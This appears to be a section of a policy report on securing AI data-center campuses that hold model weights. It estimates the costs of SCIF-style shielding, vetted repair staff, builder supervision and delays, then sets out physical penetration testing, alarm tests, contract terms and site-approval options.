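The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) lets planners price shielding separately. It calculates the extra cost of making a space a SCIF by multiplying the cost of an ordinary office building by factors for size, threat, shielding and location. For a large shielded space in the United States facing a high technical threat, the factors come to 1.4 for construction and 1.3 for security staff during the work.

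In the 2012 example, the ordinary building costs $252.40 per square foot. If that price has since doubled to about $500, the extra cost of a shielded SCIF is $1,350 per square foot ($14,500 per square meter), including about $400 per square foot for shielding. A planner could instead use the current building prices in DoD (2026), but these leave out design, cybersecurity and the installation of intrusion alarms.

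| Area secured | Size in square meters | At $500 per square foot | At $1,000 | At $1,350 | Share of $35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One enclave of 500 racks | 5,000 | $27 million | $54 million | $73 million | 0.1 to 0.2% |
| All the data halls | 60,000 | $320 million | $650 million | $870 million | 0.9 to 2.5% |
| Every floor of every building | 300,000 | $1.6 billion | $3.2 billion | $4.4 billion | 4.6 to 12.5% |

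The shielded area affects the total cost more than the price per square meter does. Keeping offices, workshops and electrical rooms outside the shield could save billions of dollars.

The draft SL5 standard also calls for shielded racks in Weight Enclaves. At $100,000 each, they would cost $50 million for one enclave and $600 million for the whole campus. Adding construction at the highest price brings the total to $123 million for one enclave (0.35 percent of capital) and $1.47 billion for the whole campus (4.2 percent).

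Electromagnetic pulses are bursts of energy that can destroy electronics. A metal shield that keeps them out also keeps signals in, so guidance on pulse protection offers a rough check on the shielding estimate. CISA's *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019) puts the cost of its strongest protection at 1 to 5 percent of the cost of a new system if designers plan for it from the start. For this campus, that would be $350 million to $1.75 billion. The estimate for all the halls falls within this range, though CISA asks for a reduction of only 80 decibels and had much smaller systems in mind.

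Shielding an area the size of the enclave has a commercial precedent. In Compliance Magazine reports that one large company had more than 100,000 square feet of a facility protected against electromagnetic pulses. That is almost twice the floor area of the example enclave, but less than a sixth of the combined area of all the halls.

### Pipes, power and fiber

A shield works only if the metal has no gaps, but a data hall needs large openings for coolant and electricity. CISA recommends welded steel plate 3 to 6 millimeters thick and as few openings as possible.

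An air-filled pipe through the wall lets out radio signals above a certain frequency, which CISA estimates in hertz as 150 million divided by the pipe's width in meters. A pipe 30 centimeters wide would let out signals above about 500 megahertz, but the draft standard requires shielding up to 10 gigahertz. To meet that requirement, each opening has to be less than 1.5 centimeters wide. CISA's solution for air vents is a mesh of metal tubes about 1 centimeter wide, each at least five times as long as it is wide.

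This would complicate liquid cooling. A 500-rack enclave produces 70 megawatts of heat. If the water warms by 10 degrees Celsius in the racks, the enclave needs about 1.7 cubic meters of water per second. At 2 meters per second, that flow would require more than 10,000 of the narrow tubes. The returning water would need as many again, and operators would have to keep all of them from clogging.

CISA's formula doesn't apply directly to these tubes, because signals can pass through a water-filled tube at about one-ninth of the frequency needed to pass through an air-filled one. Water also absorbs some of the signal, especially at high frequencies. The builder would therefore have to test a full-size pipe fitting with coolant running through it.

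Power cables can carry signals out too. CISA recommends a filter and surge protection on every line that crosses the shield. At 415 volts, a 70-megawatt enclave would draw almost 100,000 amps and need many filters. Bringing the power in at 13,800 volts would reduce the current to about 3,000 amps, but the transformers would then have to be inside the shield, where they would take up space and need maintenance. CISA also describes a motor outside the shield that turns a generator inside through a nonmetallic shaft, so no power cable crosses the shield. That could suit a small facility, but 70 megawatts would require very large machines.

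Fiber is the easiest of the three, because glass doesn't conduct electricity and a cable without metal parts can pass through a narrow metal tube in the wall. The difficulty is that fiber may have to carry weights between buildings. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster of about 100,000 GPUs and states that a larger one "inevitably spans multiple datacenter (DC) buildings". The system it describes trains several copies of the model in different buildings and combines the results over the network. A campus with 430,000 accelerators would probably have to do something similar, so weights would be present in several buildings at once. If the draft's rule confines a Weight Enclave to one building, the largest training runs may not fit inside an enclave.

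The vestibules are a rare case where one design meets two requirements. CISA recommends a pair of interlocking doors so that the shield is never open, and the draft already requires them to stop intruders. But the metal seals around the doors wear out with use. If a building has 25 repair visits a day and each crew passes through both doors twice, the doors open about 100 times a day. The site would need to test the shield regularly, not just when the building first opens.

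### Repairs

AI hardware fails often enough that technicians will be the most frequent visitors to the halls. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 training interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a cluster of about 32,000 GPUs. At eight GPUs per server, the example campus would have about 120 interruptions a day. But they also expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, which would mean about 340 a day on the campus.

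Two other figures fall between these. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one failure every 30 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, or about 200 a day at this scale. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs while training Llama 3 in 2024, which scales to almost the same rate.

Many interruptions don't require a repair. In the 32,000-GPU cluster, hardware caused 78 percent of interruptions, but some of those needed no replacement part. *Leto* (2026) cites a report from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, the share was 73 percent. One bad machine can also cause repeated interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 numerical errors to seven servers.

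Some failures need repair without causing an interruption, for example when a spare fan or power supply takes over from a broken one. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month and that many failures needed repair by the vendor. If those rates are percentages of eight-GPU servers, the campus would have about 35 to 90 failures a day. Each visiting vendor engineer would need an escort.

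A cautious plan would therefore allow for 200 hands-on repairs a day. If each repair takes two people an hour, the campus would need 146,000 hours of work a year, or about 81 full-time staff. It would need 14 people at 35 repairs a day and 138 at 340. Keeping a pair on duty at all hours in each of the eight buildings would also take about 80 people, so a lower failure rate might not reduce staffing by much.

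The two-person rule accounts for about half of those 81 people and costs roughly $8 million a year. If the provider's technicians lack the highest clearance and don't count toward the two authorized people, the campus needs 81 vetted escorts plus about 40 technicians.

If 200 broken servers a day each waited 12 hours for a second person before being repaired, about 0.2 percent of the campus would be idle on average. Even if training continued without those servers, this would waste around $13 million a year, more than the extra technicians cost, so it makes sense to delay repairs only when no second person is available.

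Technicians will probably be busiest in the early months. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators on which the longest job without a failure lasted 24 hours in March 2025 and 80 hours in July. Better software and repair procedures probably contributed. Newer hardware also doesn't always start out more reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that Nvidia's H100 had memory errors about three times as often as the older A100. A new campus may therefore need the most technicians when its staff have the least experience and builders are still on site.

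Drives caused 4.4 percent of the interruptions in Meta's cluster, many of them because a software fault had left the drive unable to accept new data. It may be impossible to erase such a drive by overwriting it, so staff should destroy it on site. At the same rate, a campus with 120 to 340 interruptions a day could have 5 to 15 drive failures daily.

### People to vet

RAND's suggested weekly checks would require about 87 people for 6,000 racks, assuming the same inspection times as before. Guards, repair staff and inspectors together come to about 370 people and cost $74 million a year.

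Securing one enclave would take far fewer people. It has a twelfth of the racks, so seven people could handle its repairs, but keeping two on duty at all hours takes ten. Adding seven inspectors and 20 guards for four extra posts brings the total to 37 people and about $7 million a year. The rest of the campus would still have its ordinary guards and technicians.

Screening 370 people every 13 months means about 28 repeat checks a month. If a fifth of the staff leave each year and half the candidates pass, the operator also has to screen about 150 candidates a year to replace them. To open with a full team, it would have to screen about 740. A developer that wants to switch to SL5 within six months needs to do most of that initial screening beforehand.

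None of these numbers includes researchers. There may be more of them, and they are harder to replace than guards.

### Builders

Anyone who works on the building before it is secure can hide a device in it or leave a gap in the shield. Government projects deal with this by controlling the workforce. According to Plante Moran, everyone who builds a SCIF must be a US citizen, certain roles require higher clearances, and security staff oversee the work continuously. These rules limit the choice of contractors and can raise prices.

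A private campus doesn't have to follow all of them, and it would struggle to do so with a workforce as large as the 3,000 people Epoch AI reports at Abilene.

In the Corps of Engineers' example of a 7,500-square-foot SCIF, security staff during construction cost $1.7 million, more than the $1.5 million for extra building work. Applying the higher-threat factor to all the data halls gives about $420 million for these staff. At $200,000 a person, that would pay for roughly 1,050 people for two years, or one for every three workers at Abilene. A campus probably wouldn't need that many, because much of the work takes place outside the halls. The model comes from far smaller projects and may overstate the cost at this scale.

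Building in stages can reduce the number of workers who need vetting. Ordinary crews could lay the foundations and put up the outer walls, and a smaller vetted crew would then install the shield and everything inside it, under supervision. A transmitter hidden in the outer concrete would be of little use once the shield was finished, because signals from the servers would no longer reach it. The vetted crew might number in the dozens for a single enclave, but shielding all the halls could require vetting most of the workforce, because the crew would have to install thousands of racks and their cooling.

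### Queues and rework

Shielding can delay the opening, and extra money doesn't always prevent that. DAVIS Construction's *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025) advises owners to allow time for ordering materials, testing, and repairs if the shield fails. The trades that install pipes, cables and security equipment have to agree early about where everything crosses the wall, because a mistake might mean cutting into welded steel after the racks have arrived.

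Competition for experienced builders could cause further delay. Area Development reported that a 2025 update to ICD 705 would require defense contractors to plan changes to their facilities, with four to five years to complete them in most cases. AI developers may therefore need the same builders at the same time as defense contractors.

Self-approval under the draft SL5 standard avoids the queue for government accreditation. A developer that also wants to host classified work, or wants the credibility of government approval, would have to wait. Neither DAVIS Construction nor Area Development gives a typical waiting time, so planners would need to ask the accrediting agency before setting an opening date.

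### A month of delay

Epoch AI models the annual cost of owning and running a large AI data center at $8.5 million per megawatt of IT power, with the price of the buildings and servers spread over their useful lives. At that rate, 833 megawatts cost $7.1 billion a year, or $590 million a month. A finished campus that sits idle saves only the cost of electricity, about 7 percent of the total in Epoch AI's model, so a month's delay at that stage wastes around $550 million.

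The loss is much smaller if the owner hasn't yet paid for the servers. It would be about $125 million a month, based on Epoch AI's figures for the buildings alone. An owner can limit the cost of delay by finishing and testing the shield before the servers arrive.

These amounts exclude lost revenue and any lost lead over competitors. Anthropic's Colossus lease costs up to $15 billion a year, or $1.25 billion a month. A month of computing can be worth far more to a developer short of computing power than the cost of the idle equipment.

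| | One enclave | All the data halls |
|---|---|---|
| Secure construction and shielded racks | $123 million | $1.47 billion |
| Share of capital cost | 0.35% | 4.2% |
| Vetted guards, repair staff and inspectors | 37 people | 370 people |
| Their annual cost | $7 million | $74 million |
| Delay to the whole finished campus that costs as much as the construction | About a week | Almost 12 weeks |

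The other halls can open before the enclave is ready. If they open on time, a month's delay to the enclave's 500 racks costs about $46 million.

### Is money the small part?

On these figures, a developer can easily afford an enclave, but it can't quickly hire a vetted workforce or rebuild a failed shield. Delays matter most in the race IFP describes, where a company that invests heavily in security can fall behind its rivals. Epoch AI has found that companies take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt, so a three-month delay could add 7 to 25 percent to the schedule.

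Shielding every floor and the racks across a whole campus would cost about $5 billion, or 14 percent of the capital cost, and a company might reasonably prefer to spend that on more computing power. Nevo's figure of tens of billions of dollars for full SL5 campuses is little help in estimating the extra cost of security, because an ordinary gigawatt campus already costs that much.

An owner can also spend more to save some of the time, by hiring a second crew, ordering spare doors and filters, or testing a full-size section of the shield before building the rest. If a site is waiting for a power connection, the shielding work may not delay the opening at all.

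The argument that money is a small part of the burden is therefore convincing for a single enclave but not for a whole campus. Construction for all the halls costs about as much as three months of delay, and neither is negligible. Staffing is hard in both cases, but 370 guards, technicians and inspectors are manageable for a project that employs thousands of builders. Researchers are the larger staffing problem, because they may not accept the screening or the slower work.

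### The weakest figures

The price of a shielded rack is the least reliable number. The enclosure has to reduce radio signals by 100 decibels while letting in 140 kilowatts of power and enough coolant to carry the heat away. If this takes custom engineering and costs $1 million per rack instead of $100,000, the campus total rises from $600 million to $6 billion, or 17 percent of the capital cost. At that price, the enclave's racks alone would cost $500 million, or 1.4 percent of the capital cost.

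Floor area is the next weakest assumption. The halls might need twice the assumed space per rack, which would double their construction cost. The SCIF prices come mostly from offices and meeting rooms, which need little cooling. Repair rates are uncertain by a factor of about ten, but this matters less because technicians cost little compared with the building.

The guard estimate could be wrong by half without changing any conclusion, so a developer with limited time should start by building one shielded rack, running it at full power and measuring what leaks out.

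## Testing and certifying the physical controls

Measuring one shielded rack shows whether the design can work. The finished building needs its own tests, because an installer may have left a gap in the shield, or guards may have learned to ignore an alarm that often goes off falsely.

### From penetration tests to red teams

At SL1, RAND expects only a yearly internal review. At SL2, an accredited outside organization has to review the system and try to break into it before the developer considers it secure. RAND does not mention testing the building at either level.

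Physical penetration tests start at SL3. Hired testers try to get past the defenses, for example by following an employee through a door, and report which attempts worked. At this level RAND also calls for an elite outside team with substantial funding, access to the system's design, and employee credentials so that it can act as a dishonest insider. The same approach can be used to test a building's physical security. A tester who has a technician's badge and a genuine repair order and tries to smuggle out a dummy drive simulates a bribed technician more realistically than one who climbs the fence.

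Testers have to attack each of RAND's independent layers separately, and RAND counts the whole system as failing if any layer fails. A provider therefore fails if the locks let a tester through, even if a guard then catches them.

At SL4, RAND adds physical red-teaming of the protected setup. A red team has a goal, such as reaching a rack, and chooses how to achieve it. RAND wants an outside team with a proven record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services.

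SL4 also includes continual tests that try to get data out. Software inside the protected setup tries to copy itself and contact an internet address, a method some practitioners call blue-dye testing. It can run day and night, so it may catch a recently connected cable, but it won't find a leak through the power line or a drive carried out in someone's pocket. Human testers therefore also start from the server and look for routes that the software would miss. Both kinds of test should use a dummy file, so that a successful attempt doesn't leak the real weights.

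The only new test of the building that RAND adds at SL5 is a weekly equipment inspection, so an SL5 site would face the same kind of red team as an SL4 site.

Break-in tests are better at revealing weaknesses than at showing that a site is secure. If a site stops all five independent attempts, the true success rate for such attempts could still be as high as 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/5)). Stopping 20 out of 20 lowers that limit to 14 percent. These limits apply only to attackers like the testers, and few customers will pay for a team that matches an OC4 operation, with 100 people, a year of preparation and $10 million. Giving the testers floor plans and guard schedules makes up for some of this difference, because a real attacker might need months to get them.

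Red teams also can't easily find out which technicians would take a bribe. RAND suggests occasional integrity tests for employees at SL4. It is unclear how well these tests predict misconduct, but RAND notes that some types deter it.

### An acceptance sequence for a tenant

A tenant can base much of its test plan on the US government's rules for SCIFs, which set passing standards for some of the equipment. The tenant should complete all the tests before any weights arrive, using simulated repairs to test the logs.

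| Step | Sign of failure | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect during construction | Builders closed a wall before anyone checked inside it | Flaws in parts from the factory |
| Measure the shielding | Any door, pipe or frequency falls short of the specification | Wear in the door seals |
| Time the alarm response | Guards arrive late, or reset the alarm without looking inside | Whether the guards could stop an armed team |
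| Reconcile entry logs with work orders | An entry with no job, or a job on a machine with no fault | Theft during a genuine repair |
| Sweep for devices | Searchers miss a harmless device that the tenant planted | Devices built into the equipment |
| Run an unannounced entry test | The tester reaches a rack, or staff notice and tell nobody | Attackers with more time, money or inside help |
| Repeat after major maintenance | A control that passed before now fails | Changes that nobody reported |

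On SCIF projects that need closer supervision, construction surveillance technicians watch the builders. The Society of American Military Engineers' *Creating SCIFs that Secure and Inspire* describes them as Top Secret-cleared US citizens with building experience. Everything that goes into the SCIF, "from bags of screws to entire air handlers", stays in secure storage after inspection or approval. On a gigawatt campus, handling materials this way is realistic only for what goes inside the shield.

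The tenant should have the shielding measured twice at every door and pipe fitting, first with the room empty and then with coolant flowing and the racks at full power. If a reading is 60 decibels where the specification calls for 100, then 10,000 times as much signal power is escaping as the specification allows. In Compliance Magazine warns that citing both ICD 705 and NSA 94-106 can cause confusion, so the contract should state the required figure. The measurements show how much signal the enclosure blocks, but a TEMPEST specialist should assess whether an eavesdropper could recover a key from what still gets out.

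**Alarms.** In the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's test for motion sensors, a tester takes four steps, one per second, pauses for a few seconds and repeats this throughout the room from different directions. The alarm must go off in at least three of every four trials. A sensor that detects only half of such movements has a 31 percent chance of passing one set of four trials but only a 0.3 percent chance of passing five sets in a row. Door switches must trigger before the door has opened by more than its own thickness. SCIF staff repeat the alarm tests every six months.

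The center also limits false alarms to one per alarm zone every 30 days. On a campus with 100 zones, that would allow more than three false alarms a day. Guards might then assume that every alarm was false, so a large site needs a stricter limit.

To measure response time, the tenant should trigger a sensor in the farthest hall at night without warning the guards, repeat the test several times, and judge the site by the slowest result. Each measurement should run until someone enters the hall, because a guard without SenL-5 clearance could reach a Red Zone within 5 minutes and then have to wait at the door for an escort. At a SCIF, guards protect the site until a cleared person arrives to inspect the interior, which can take up to 60 minutes unless the accrediting official sets another limit. An hour is too long for a hall of running servers, so some of the guards need SenL-5 clearance.

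At 200 repairs a day with two people each, a campus would log about 12,000 repair entries a month. If half a percent didn't match a work order, someone would have to explain 60 of them. The tenant should also compare work orders with the servers' fault records, because a recruited technician could invent a repair. The paper logbook that RAND requires at SL4 also helps, because an attacker who alters the badge system can't change what a guard wrote down.

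A sweep for hidden devices that finds nothing is good evidence only if the searchers are skilled. A tenant can test their skill by hiding ten harmless devices before the sweep. If the searchers find only six, their clean report on the rest of the hall is weak evidence that nothing else is hidden there. Only US government teams may sweep SCIFs, so a private developer will probably have to hire a commercial team and assess its skill itself.

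The building's owner has to give written permission for an entry test, or the testers are trespassing. Someone in the control room must be able to stop the test, especially where guards are armed. As few people as possible should know the date, because otherwise the test measures how staff perform when they expect an intruder.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2010), in *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information*, requires a new accreditation after major modifications, or when the threat or the sensitivity of the work changes. By the same reasoning, a developer should repeat the tests before it moves a much more capable model into a hall, even if the building has not changed.

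### What a tenant can put in the contract

A tenant can't run most of these tests without the provider's consent. A customer that rents a few servers in a shared hall will probably have to accept the same audit reports as other customers, while a developer that leases a whole campus for billions of dollars can negotiate its own terms.

The SCIF rules are a good model for inspection rights. A SCIF must admit properly cleared inspectors without delay, and they may come outside working hours if the visit is urgent. In a shared hall, the provider could reasonably object that inspectors would see other customers' equipment, though this objection is weak on a single-tenant campus. An assessor whom both sides trust could inspect the shared hall instead.

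A tenant needs to know who can reach its racks, but a foreign intelligence service that obtained a list of those people could use it to choose whom to recruit. The provider could replace each name with a code and share only the person's job, employer, last screening date and access rights. A tenant's representative could then check the names on site without taking a copy. Privacy law may limit what the provider can share about each person's screening.

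For **incident notice**, the contract should list the events the provider must report. Otherwise, the provider may decide that finding a transmitter or missing a rack key isn't an incident. A delay of several days, like C I Host's after its 2007 robbery, would be far too long. The provider should report a forced data hall door within minutes, because the developer may need to revoke keys while intruders are still in the building, but notice of a lost badge could wait a few hours.

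The tenant also needs a way to enforce these terms. When a SCIF's security is unsatisfactory, the accrediting official can suspend its accreditation, close it until someone fixes the fault, and have the secrets moved to another SCIF. A tenant could negotiate a similar right to move its weights out and stop paying. But AI computing is scarce, so a tenant with nowhere else to go may not use this right, and the provider will know that.

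### Who should approve the site

The SL5 Task Force leaves approval to a company officer, whereas US intelligence facilities need a government accreditor.

The best argument for self-approval is that many developers have no alternative. Government accreditation depends on a sponsor, and SAME (2026) places the accrediting official's sponsorship at the start of a project. For Navy projects, officials must first certify that there is a clear operational need for the SCIF and that no existing SCIF would do (NAVFAC 2022). A campus that only trains commercial models would struggle to show such a need. RAND doesn't require government accreditation even at SL5. A company officer also knows the hardware and can approve an urgent change quickly.

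Self-approval is weak because the officer works for the company that wants to open the campus. An idle campus is expensive, so an officer who finds a leaking shield a week before opening will be under pressure to sign anyway.

A government accreditor has much less reason to care about the opening date and can consult classified information about threats. The TEMPEST authority, who has the final say on emissions, is also a government employee, according to SAME (2024). ODNI's accreditation letters record every waiver, including which standard the site fails to meet and when the site should comply. A company that approves its own site should keep the same kind of record.

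Government approval also has gaps. Official reviews of a SCIF can be five years apart, long enough for an operator to replace every server in an AI data hall. Adamo Security's *What's different in ICS 705-02, released in early 2022*, a vendor's account, reports that accreditations must now include an expiration date where applicable, but this helps only if the date is early enough. Some developers may also consider their own government a possible attacker.

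Independent assessors are one compromise. They can already use ISO/IEC 22237-6, a standard for the physical security of data centers (ISO, 2024). But the Foundation for American Innovation found that AI developers and operators lack a consistent, proven basis for assurance, and in July 2026 the Security Industry Association was still preparing its detailed guidance on physical security. For now, an assessor would have to work mainly from RAND's benchmarks and the draft SL5 standard. An assessor paid by the company may hesitate to fail it, so the tenant should help choose the assessor and receive the full report directly.

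Another compromise is for the government to advise developers without accrediting their sites. RAND already tells developers to consult government bodies about the full requirements for SL5. A government specialist could review the shielding plans and warn of threats that a private assessor wouldn't know about. But an adviser can't close the site, and a company could ignore the advice and still advertise that it had consulted the government.

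For SL4 and SL5, the two compromises work best together. The assessor can refuse to approve the site, and the government can supply threat information that the assessor lacks. The company's officer would still have to decide whether to accept the remaining risks, but could no longer hide a failed test from the tenant.

### Judging claims that must stay secret

Customers and the public usually have to judge a developer's security without seeing the tests. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that outside auditors had reviewed its initial design for the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. It also listed four certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, and said it would keep hiring outside experts to probe its infrastructure and products. But its report contains no outside review of physical security at the companies that host its models, so readers can't tell whether anyone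 has tested one of those buildings by trying to get in.

Anthropic has since promised an outside reviewer for its risk reports. That reviewer could fill the gap, but only if allowed to examine the hosts' data centers as well as Anthropic's own arguments.

A developer can safely publish facts about its testing, though publishing a red team's full report would help thieves. ODNI's *SCIF Fixed Facility Checklist* asks for the dates of the last device sweep, official review and self-inspection, and whether the site corrected the faults found in the sweep and the review. A developer could add how many entry tests it ran, how many succeeded, who carried them out and which areas the testers couldn't enter. It could withhold details of any fault until it had fixed the problem.

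Outsiders should be suspicious of a perfect record, because the tests may have been easy. A developer that reports two successful break-ins out of ten attempts, followed by repairs and a second round in which all ten attempts failed, has given better evidence than one that reports no successful break-ins but doesn't say how many were attempted.

A developer can also publish a hash of the confidential report. A hash is a short code calculated from the text, and it changes if anyone alters a word. If the weights are later stolen, a court or regulator can use the hash to check that the developer hasn't rewritten the report since then, although this doesn't establish that the original report was honest.
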